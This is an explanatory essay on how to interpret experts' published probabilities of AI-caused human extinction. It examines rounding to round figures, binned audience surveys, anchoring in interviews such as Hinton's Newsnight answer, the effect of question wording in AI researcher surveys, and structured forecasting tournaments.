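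The setting may also affect whether people round. According to *Video in Survey Interviews*, more people gave at least one rounded answer to a live interviewer on video than in a web survey. Those questions weren't about AI, but podcast guests also answer a live interviewer, often with only a few seconds to choose a number.

### The 10s and 50s in published estimates

The popular online table of p(doom) figures listed 39 people in autumn 2026. Seventeen of them gave 10% or 50%, either as a single estimate or as one end of a range. Of the table's figures above 1% and up to 99%, only Buterin's 12% is not a multiple of five.

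Seven people in the table have a number strictly between 30% and 70%, and all seven have 50%. If speakers round to the nearest value in the table, 50% could stand for any belief between about 40% and 60%, while 10% would cover only about 7.5% to 12.5%.

Counting neighbours, as in the survey example, would make all seven 50s look like excess. But seven is a tiny number, and these people were answering different questions. Their own words or notes are more useful, where they exist:

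- **Shane Legg (2011, human extinction within a year of human-level AI)** said he didn't know before offering 5–50%, so his 50% is one end of a guess.
- **Geoffrey Hinton (June 2024, existential threat, no period)** said "more than 50%", so he thinks the threat is more likely than not. That isn't a shrug.
- **Paul Christiano (April 2023, humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI)** gave 46%, which the table rounds up.
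- **Geoffrey Irving (October 2026, if someone creates artificial superintelligence, no period)** has a 50% that, according to a note in the table, reflects his "personal uncertainty". Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The note could mean that he has no idea, or only that he is speaking for himself.
- **Emad Mostaque (December 2024)**, a co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, has a bare 50% with no event, period or condition, so the table gives no clue to what he meant.

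The other two, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) and former interim OpenAI chief executive Emmett Shear (undated), both have ranges of 5–50%. According to the table, Aaronson's range depends on the definition of doom and includes scenarios where humans doom themselves and AI plays a part.

The cluster at 10% is larger. Eleven people have a figure of 10%, compared with seven who have 5% and two who have 15%. At least two of the eleven figures, those listed for Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, aren't the speaker's own estimate. Several others are limits, like Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%". People may choose 10% as a limit because it sounds like the point where a risk becomes serious. If so, their best guess could be well above or below it.

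### The Harvard event survey

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He gave a 13-minute talk, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

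Kestin and Soares asked attendees for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They set no deadline and told people to assume that AI companies go largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Respondents chose one of seven bins instead of writing a number. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its bin.

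| Bin | Description in the survey | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | more likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | near certain | 97.5% |

The median answer moved from the 40–60% bin before the talk to the 60–80% bin afterwards, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. But people could only choose a bin, so the median person may have believed 61% after the talk. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same bin. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median seems to jump by 20 points because it crossed a boundary between bins.

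Bins can hide a large change in someone's estimate and exaggerate a small one. A person who went from 41% to 59% would stay in the same bin, while one who went from 59% to 61% would change bins. Yann LeCun's figure of under 0.01% (April 2024, for AI wiping out humanity, with no time period given) falls in the same bottom bin as 4%, which is at least 400 times as large.

A 40–60% answer in this survey might mean a considered 57%, an exact even chance or no opinion. The bin was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which is very close to the "fifty-fifty" that people use when they have no idea. The survey also had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had to choose a bin or skip the question. Offering explicit options removed 50% answers that expressed no view for Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, but it may not have done so here.

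Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were, on a five-point scale that started at "Not at all confident (pure guess)". The average was 2.72 before the event and 3.02 after. Comparing each person's confidence with their bin would show whether the pure guesses were concentrated in the middle, but the published results don't include that comparison.

A survey's format and audience can also affect the answers. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a version of the Harvard question with any number they liked, and without the assumption that companies go unimpeded. Their median was 5%, a tenth of the midpoint for the Harvard audience before the talk. Kestin and Soares think the gap probably reflects several differences, including the bins, the added assumption, the years between the surveys and the Harvard audience's choice to attend a talk with an alarming title. At Harvard, an answer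 of exactly 5% would also have counted as 12.5%, the midpoint of the 5–20% bin.

### What a second digit is worth

People round so much that it is unclear whether distinguishing 12% from 10% is useful. Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, doubted that the difference between a 7-in-10 chance and a 6-in-10 chance reflects anything but the analyst's conviction. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The tournament's 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

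The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. They used two bins to represent phrases like "we judge that", three to represent low, medium and high confidence, and seven to represent a typical list of probability words.

| Number of bins | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
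|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% worse | 0.5% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three | 11.8% worse | 5.9% worse | 236.1% worse |
| Two | 31.4% worse | 15.0% worse | 562.0% worse |

A few questions pushed up the superforecasters' average losses, but their median loss with seven bins was still 10.2%. On average, a superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

Rounding reduces accuracy most near 0% and 100%. If a calibrated forecaster says 3%, her expected Brier score is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029. Rounding her forecast to the midpoint of one of three equal bins changes it to 16.7%, which raises the expected score by (0.167 − 0.03)² to 0.048, about 64% worse. A forecast of 45% would be rounded to 50%, making her expected score only 1% worse. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in forecasting rare atrocities, that precision helped accuracy especially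 for very rare events.

Someone who says 12% in an interview about AI doesn't necessarily know more than someone who says 10%. The superforecasters' second digit was meaningful, but the tournament organisers had picked them from the top 2% of performers after scoring a year of forecasts. People who had taken an hour's training, worked in a team or answered more questions could also make finer distinctions. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers allowed for accuracy, so a Nobel Prize or a senior job at an AI company isn't a good reason to trust the extra digit.

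Ordinary forecasters gained much less from precision at the low end, where most published AI estimates lie. When the researchers replaced everyone's forecasts below about 14% with a single midpoint, scores became 3.4% worse on average but slightly better on the median question. Superforecasters' scores became 85.8% worse on average. Small probabilities are worth stating precisely if the forecaster is good at estimating them, which someone without a track record hasn't shown.

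The questions were also much easier than a question about AI catastrophe. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, and none of the questions ran for several years. Friedman and colleagues point out that their data don't measure precision over longer periods. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the museum that worries about "false precision" can be justified, although coarse scales lose information in geopolitical forecasting.

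Sometimes a probability looks precise only because it was calculated from round numbers. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio gave three inputs for estimating the probability that human-level AI arrives within a decade and that AI, or people using it, causes a catastrophe. If all three are 50%, multiplying them gives 12.5%, which is no more precise than "fifty-fifty". If any of the 50% figures meant "I don't know", the 12.5% also means "I don't know".

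Buterin's 12% may still be an accurate report of what he believes, and there is no reason to round it to 10% when recording it. But if another speaker says 10% for the same event, the two-point difference is not worth arguing about.

### Questions to ask about a 50%

The easiest way to find out what a speaker means is to ask. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. After each answer, they asked whether it was a good estimate or the person did not know the chances. An interviewer can ask almost the same question about AI, then check whether the speaker treats a 50% answer as a probability.

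| Question | Suggests an even chance | Suggests "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Is that a good estimate, or do you not know the chances? | "A good estimate" | "I don't know" |
| What is the chance by 2036, and what is it by 2100? | a higher figure for 2100 | 50% for both |
| What is the chance that every human dies, and what is the chance that humanity loses control but survives? | figures that fit with the original 50% | 50% for each |
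| Of 100 civilisations in our position, how many would suffer this? | about 50, with a reason | a very different number, or no answer |

The question about civilisations uses the population wording that reduced the number of 50% answers in the 2000 study. The question is odd, and no experiment has shown that it works for AI, but it stops people from answering with a stock phrase. The question about dates can mislead if the speaker thinks nearly all the danger will come before 2036, because they could then sensibly give almost the same figure for both dates. An interviewer should ask why the figures are so close before concluding that the speaker meant "I don't know".

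Bets can help test a 50% estimate when people will be around to see the outcome. If someone gives a 50% chance that a company builds superhuman AI by 2036, you can offer them a choice between a prize if that happens and the same prize if a coin lands heads. You can then offer a choice between a prize if it doesn't happen and the same prize for heads. Someone who believes the chance is even shouldn't care which they take. If they choose the coin both times, they are probably avoiding a gamble whose odds they don't know.

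Nobody can ask a follow-up question in a recorded interview, so the reader has to rely on what the speaker said just before or after the number. If that doesn't show whether the speaker meant 50% as an estimate, the reader can write "50%, or no estimate" and calculate any average both with and without it. In a group of five where the other four say 5%, including the 50% answer raises the average from 5% to 14%.

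## Check which number and which question came first

A speaker who answers "10%" may have settled on that figure long ago or may have just heard it from the interviewer. An *anchor* is a number that people see or hear before answering and that pulls their answer towards it. The wording of a question can also shift the answer, sometimes by far more than an anchor does. To check for either effect, readers need to see the question as well as the answer.

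### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known anchoring experiment. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

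One way to measure the strength of an anchor is to divide the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

A result of 0 would mean that people ignored the wheel, and 1 that their answers moved as far as the wheel did.

Klein and colleagues (2014) ran a related test in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project with 6,344 participants in 36 groups. Participants read a true but unhelpful limit instead of a random number, then made an estimate. For example, some read that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco, others read that it is less than 6,000 miles away, and both groups estimated the distance. Over four such questions, the effect size d ranged from about 1.2 to about 2.4. Even at 1.2, nearly nine in ten people in the group with higher estimates are above the other group's average. But a true limit contains some information,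 so part of the shift may have been sensible, and a random number could well have a smaller effect.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from being influenced by a number they have just seen. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had a few dozen German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months after a roll of 3 and about eight months after a roll of 9. These people pass or request sentences for a living, but nobody has practice at estimating the risk of extinction.

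### Why the first number matters

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*. People start from the anchor and move away from it, but they stop too soon, at the first value that seems acceptable. Someone who finds anything between 3% and 30% acceptable will end up near 30% after starting from 50%, and near 3% after starting from 1%.

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed that anchoring works through *selective accessibility*. When people consider whether the anchor could be right, they think of facts that fit it, and those facts are still on their minds when they give their own estimate. The psychologists asked some people whether Gandhi, who died at 78, had died before or after the age of 9, and asked others whether he had died before or after 140. Both numbers are absurd, yet the first group guessed about 50 on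 average and the second about 67.

People may also take the number as a hint, since somebody who mentions a figure in ordinary conversation usually has a reason. This can't easily explain the wheel or Gandhi's age, but it fits interviews well, where the presenter is often quoting an expert the guest respects. It can be reasonable for the guest to move towards that expert's number. But the guest's answer is then partly the expert's opinion, and a listener who already knows the expert's opinion shouldn't count it twice.

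### Hinton on Newsnight

In September 2026 the BBC programme *Newsnight* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton after Evan Hubinger's post about extinction. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked if he would put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at "greater than 10%". Hinton replied that humanity had never created beings that might soon be smarter than itself. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate". Derbyshire repeated the figure and he said "Yes".

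The BBC's own post of 9 September, which NDTV Profit embeds, quotes only the end of the exchange: Derbyshire's restatement, Hinton's "Yes" and her reaction. The post does mention that they were discussing an Anthropic researcher's prediction, but someone who saw only a headline about Hinton and 10% could easily think he had arrived at the number himself.

Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10%, and Derbyshire asked about more than 10%, but Hinton accepted 10%, without the "more than". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* opens by applying his "not an unreasonable estimate" to a prediction of more than 10%, but the words it later quotes from him refer to 10%. The ten-year period comes from the question. Hinton did not repeat it in the published quotations, and Derbyshire left it out when she restated his answer.

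Accepting a suggested number is weaker evidence of what someone believes than volunteering one, because people accept a wide range of numbers. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to believe 3%, 10% or 30%. The chances below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

| What the speaker believes | Chance of accepting an offered 10% as reasonable | Chance of volunteering 10% |
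|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 10% |
| 10% | 95% | 70% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% |

Before the interview, the listener gives each belief a probability of one in three. If the speaker accepts an offered 10%, the probability that they really believe 10% rises to 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.95 + 0.60) = 44%, so they still more likely than not believe something else. If they volunteer 10%, it rises to 0.70 / (0.10 + 0.70 + 0.10) = 78%. If the presenter had offered 5% or 20%, the same person might have accepted that too, and the headlines would have carried a different number.

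The more informative part of Hinton's answer is probably his rejection of a low figure. NDTV reported that he said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, a figure that nobody had offered him in the published accounts. He did not reject any figure as too high. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) similarly interprets the 10% as a level that Hinton did not find illogical, rather than as his prediction.

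### What would show independence

The best evidence that an anchor did not produce an answer is a record of the speaker's view from before they saw the anchor. There is such a record for Hinton: TechSpot reported that in a 2025 CBS interview he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would eventually take control from humans. Fortune reported that he also said the probability was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. So he was rejecting 1% as too low long before Hubinger's post.

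The record doesn't show whether he would have chosen 10% for the question on *Newsnight*. Losing control includes more outcomes than everyone dying, and the 2025 figure had no deadline. His late-2024 range of 10–20% for extinction covered thirty years, so it implies a lower risk over ten. Either he had become more worried by 2026, or the number he was offered raised his estimate, or he politely accepted a figure somewhat higher than his own.

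Hinton had changed his mind about timing. Infobae quotes him as telling *Newsnight* that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now "perhaps 10 years, perhaps less" (translated from Spanish). These timelines more likely refer to the arrival of AI smarter than people, since Hinton used the same "30 to 50 years" about that in 2023, although Infobae's headline connects them with extinction. If he now expects such AI within a decade, a higher ten-year risk makes sense without anchoring.

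Even his older figures were not entirely independent. Fortune reported that in the 2025 interview he said he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk", and in 2024 he said his 10–20% took other people's opinions into account. His *Newsnight* answer therefore adds little to Hubinger's post as evidence for 10% in particular, though it does show that a prominent scientist outside Anthropic doesn't find the figure absurd.

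Other signs that a speaker's figure is independent of the interviewer's are easier to look for in a long interview. A speaker who is offered 10% and answers 4% has at least moved away from the anchor. One who gives the same figure to two interviewers who offered different numbers probably isn't following either. The speaker's reasons are also a sign of independence if they support a particular size of risk. Hinton's examples on *Newsnight*, such as engineered viruses and cyberattacks, explain how AI might kill people, but they are as consistent with a 2% risk as with a 40% risk.

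### Percentages and odds

People's answers to a question about extinction can also depend on whether they have to give a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the general public as well as the specialists in its 2022 tournament. One question was about the risk of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, not just AI. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million.

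The first answer is 1.5 million times the second, a far larger gap than any anchoring experiment with a wheel or dice has produced. A gap that large suggests that most respondents had no stable probability in mind.

Asking for a percentage probably makes people's answers about rare events too high. Most people answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, while a one-in-a-million chance is 0.0001%. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may say 1% or 5% to mean "small", without noticing that 5% is the chance of rolling a 1 on a twenty-sided die.

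The odds format can mislead in the other direction. It is easy to add three zeros to "1 in 30,000", which makes the risk a thousand times smaller. The examples may also anchor people's answers. If they include events with odds of one in several million, people may give extinction similar odds because it feels equally remote. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century. The public's median for all causes together was about thirty times lower, which is very hard to defend if Ord is even roughly right about asteroids.

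The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change had the larger effect. The comparison also covers only the public. AI researchers' answers may shift much less, because researchers are more used to probabilities and 10% is as easy to write as "1 in 10". The result is a good reason to distrust a poll in which ordinary people put AI extinction at 2% or 5%, particularly if the percentage is reported as a measure of fear.

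Polls that use words instead of numbers have the same problem. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of people thought AI was somewhat or very likely to end the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked people that year to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Both results can be accurate, because only the second question made people choose one cause over the others.

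### The AI Impacts questions

AI Impacts tested how wording affects researchers' answers. Its 2023 survey used three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher saw only one version and some skipped it, so the samples add up to 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
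|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row is odd. If humanity loses control of AI and dies out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the second event is part of the first and can't be more probable. Yet the median for the narrower event was twice as high. The 2022 survey found the same two medians, 5% and 10%, with about 150 researchers answering each question.

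Part of the explanation is that most people chose round numbers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. The 51.4% must be for the question about control, since only that version had a median of 10%. If ten of its 661 respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, its median would have been below 10%, like those of the other versions.

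The means differ by only 3.2 points, but the wording probably did raise the answers somewhat. If individual answers typically vary by about 25 points, two random groups of these sizes would differ by at least 3.2 points in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

Mentioning a cause can make an outcome seem more likely because it gives people a story to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it also requires an invasion, but the invasion gives a reason for the suspension. Similarly, the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI" may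 have made the outcome seem more likely to researchers who would not otherwise have thought about control.

Each researcher answered only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who saw both versions would probably have noticed the inconsistency and corrected an answer. A person who gives a p(doom) in an interview has also answered only one version, and a listener can't tell what they would have said to another.

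AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the main figures. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, which set no deadline, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

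The mean answer to the same question rose by only about two points in a year, from 16.2% to 18.3%, but the median rose from 5% to 10%, so a headline could say that researchers' fear of extinction had doubled. Over all three versions in the new survey, the mean was 18.2% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so if slightly fewer had done so, the median would again have dropped to a lower round number.

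The sample size is easy to misreport. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10%, and says 1,489 people answered. According to Portfolio, that number covers the three versions combined, so fewer people answered the general question. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled.

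Wording mattered even more when the AI Impacts team asked when AI would reach certain abilities. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, 56 years later. Yet it is hard to see what would stop machines that can do every task better and more cheaply from doing every job. The team doesn't know why the gap is so large, Portfolio reports, though the different definitions may be part of it.

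The choice of milestone could also affect answers about risk. A researcher who has just been thinking about a milestone forecast for 2042 may give a higher probability of extinction this century than one who has been thinking about a milestone forecast for 2098. Over the four surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Those dates are comparable because AI Impacts asked about the same milestone each time.

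In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts also asked researchers to assume that such machines existed and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes. The median for the worst category, "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction), was 5% both times. Because this question includes a condition and lists good outcomes alongside the extremely bad one, it isn't a fourth measurement of the same probability.

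### Other people's figures

Published estimates can also anchor people's answers. On the day *Newsnight* posted its clip, Axios listed Hubinger's figure with those of Hinton, Musk and Dario Amodei. Anyone asked for a p(doom) that week had very likely seen a number near 10% or 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its tournament participants earlier expert estimates, when it had them, as background reading. This informed people who knew little about a subject, but it also made their first answers less independent.

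Such influence is hard to detect, as Joseph Carlsmith's work shows. In 2021 he multiplied probabilities for six steps and estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In a discussion of the draft, he listed the public estimates that came to mind most readily, which were Ord's 10% by 2100 and two survey medians of 5%. His argument may have led him to 5% on its own, or he may have adjusted some of the six probabilities until the product looked familiar. He may not have been able to tell which, and his wider range of 0.1% to 40% is consistent with either.

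One reader of that draft complained that cautious writers make this worse. The reader cited a 2016 post in which Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of "at least 10%" within 20 years, and "at least 1%" if he wanted to be very safe. A minimum is easier to defend than a best guess, and it may be enough to justify working on the problem. But the reader argued that people then fix on the lowest number and never learn what the writer expects. Carlsmith replied that exaggerating to be careful has risks too, and that he was trying to give his best guess.

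The reader offered no measurements, but the handling of Hubinger's figure fits the complaint. His "more than 10%" had become 10% by the time Hinton agreed to it. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) then listed "Hinton's 10%" and Hubinger's "greater than 10%" as "different numbers on the same claim", next to figures from Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone reading that list would count two experts near 10%, although Hinton was responding to Hubinger. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) shows the connection more clearly, describing Hinton's remark as an echo of Hubinger's.

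People who are new to a subject are probably the easiest to influence. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Kestin and Soares also asked how much people had heard about AI risk before. Of the 15 who had heard a little, nine raised their answer after the talk and discussion, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it. The newcomers had heard arguments as well as opinions, so they may have had good reasons to change their answers. Kestin and Soares also mention social pressure as a possible cause, though the poll was anonymous.

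### An order for the questions

An interviewer can limit most of these effects by leaving all numbers until late in the conversation. No experiment has tested the following order on AI risk, but each step deals with a problem described above.

1. **Agree on the event.** Ask which outcome the guest has in mind, by what date, and on what assumptions.
2. **Ask for reasons on both sides.** Someone who has just described how AI could escape control should also describe what might prevent it.
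3. **Ask for the number without offering one.** "What probability would you give that?" is better than "Is it more than 10%?" In a panel, everyone should write down a figure before anyone speaks.
4. **Ask for it in another form.** A guest who says 2% can be asked whether 1 in 50 sounds right. Leave out examples of rare events, which could become new anchors.
5. **Ask about a wider and a narrower event.** If extinction through loss of control comes out higher than extinction from AI in general, let the guest revise one of them.
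6. **Try figures far away on both sides.** Ask whether 0.1% would be too low and 90% too high, then move inwards until the guest stops objecting.
7. **Mention other people's estimates last.** Ask which ones the guest had already seen, and whether hearing the others changes the answer. Keep both the earlier figure and the revised one.

With a recorded interview, a reader can only go back to the question and note who said the number first. The entry for Hinton would list the date (September 2026), the outcome (AI kills all humans), and the time frame given in the question (within a decade). It would also note that he accepted 10% when the presenter raised it and called 1% "very foolish".

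## Compare the number with scored forecasts

Nobody will score the probability a person gives in an interview, even a well-conducted one. Researchers have asked groups of forecasters similar questions about AI under stricter conditions, with fixed wording, written reasons and payment for accuracy. The forecasters' typical answers are far below the figures that make headlines. Readers can use these answers to see how unusual an informal estimate is, though the forecasters have also made some large mistakes about AI.

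### What structured methods fix

Scientists who need experts' estimates, such as how soon a volcano might erupt, have developed several procedures for *elicitation* (obtaining a probability from a person). In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert privately answers the same written question with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss the differences. Each expert then answers again in private, and the facilitator averages the new answers. The discussion mainly catches misunderstandings and isn't meant to force agreement. For example, it may reveal that one person was counting a loss of control as "doom" while the others meant extinction.

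The mathematician Roger Cooke's method adds a test in which experts answer questions from their own field that the analyst knows the answers to but they don't. For each question, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. An expert is calibrated if about one in ten of her ranges misses the true value. If six in ten miss, her answer to the real question gets little or no weight.

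In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a three-round Delphi study that MIT researchers ran in late 2025, with 272 experts and 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This resembles Evan Hubinger's figure, but a catastrophe in the study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

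A forecasting tournament goes furthest, because the organisers write rules for deciding each outcome and reward the people who turn out to be right.

| Method | Question | Reasons | Revision | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | improvised, often vague | whatever fits the conversation | rare | none |
| Delphi | fixed wording | shared anonymously | after each round | none |
| IDEA | fixed wording | discussed by the group | once, in private | none, unless organisers add test questions |
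| Cooke's method | fixed wording | recorded by the analyst | usually none | on test questions |
| Tournament | fixed wording, deadline and rules for the outcome | written down by forecasters | repeated, until the close | on the outcome, if it arrives in time |

If nobody knows how hard it is to control superhuman AI, an estimate revised three times is still a guess, because no procedure can supply evidence that doesn't exist. But the guess will be more considered, and the reader will at least know what it is about.

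### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity, 32 of whom specialised in AI. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, has the 89 and the 80 the wrong way round.)

The experts were volunteers and probably not typical of their fields. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

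An expert average can depend heavily on who is surveyed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about the long-run effect of machines that could do most human jobs, assuming that such machines will exist. People who had attended conferences on human-level AI gave "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" an average probability of 24%, while the most-cited AI researchers gave it an average of 8%.

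Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described the tournament's main questions in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants gave probabilities for extinction and for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave these for several dates and causes, including AI, nuclear war and disease. For AI, extinction also included a collapse to fewer than 5,000 people.

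The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams from their own group, and later argued with the other group. They could revise their forecasts as they went, and the organisers paid prizes for good written arguments.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody can wait until 2100 for a reward. For dates after 2030, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The hope is that people who think carefully about a question will also be able to predict what other careful people conclude.

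Hadshar gives these medians for events caused by AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

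People often misquote these results. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave the experts' probability of extinction by 2100 as 6%, but that figure covers every cause and every kind of expert. AI experts gave 3% for extinction caused by AI alone. IDM reports the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as "near 3 per cent", which leaves out the superforecasters, who were three-quarters of the people answering that question.

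In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within a decade at more than 10%. That is at least nine times the AI experts' median for 2050 in the table and over 300 times the superforecasters', even though their period ends 14 years after his. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of the gap could come from the four years of news in between.

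In a survey after the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for human extinction from AI by 2100. When the organisers told them to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour) by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Doubt that AGI would arrive therefore doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' low figures.

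The reciprocal scores seem to favour the lower figures. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, although only five experts were in that group. Hadshar explains that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The scores therefore don't necessarily show that more careful thinkers see less danger. The method also can't detect an error that most participants share, since whoever anticipates the error will score well.

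The organisers didn't test whether the participants' percentages would fall, as the public's did, if they had to answer in odds.

### Months of argument and little movement

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would settle on good predictions together. In most risk categories, the groups did not reach agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

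Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nothing will soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Some participants recalled more ordinary reasons. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said they had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects.

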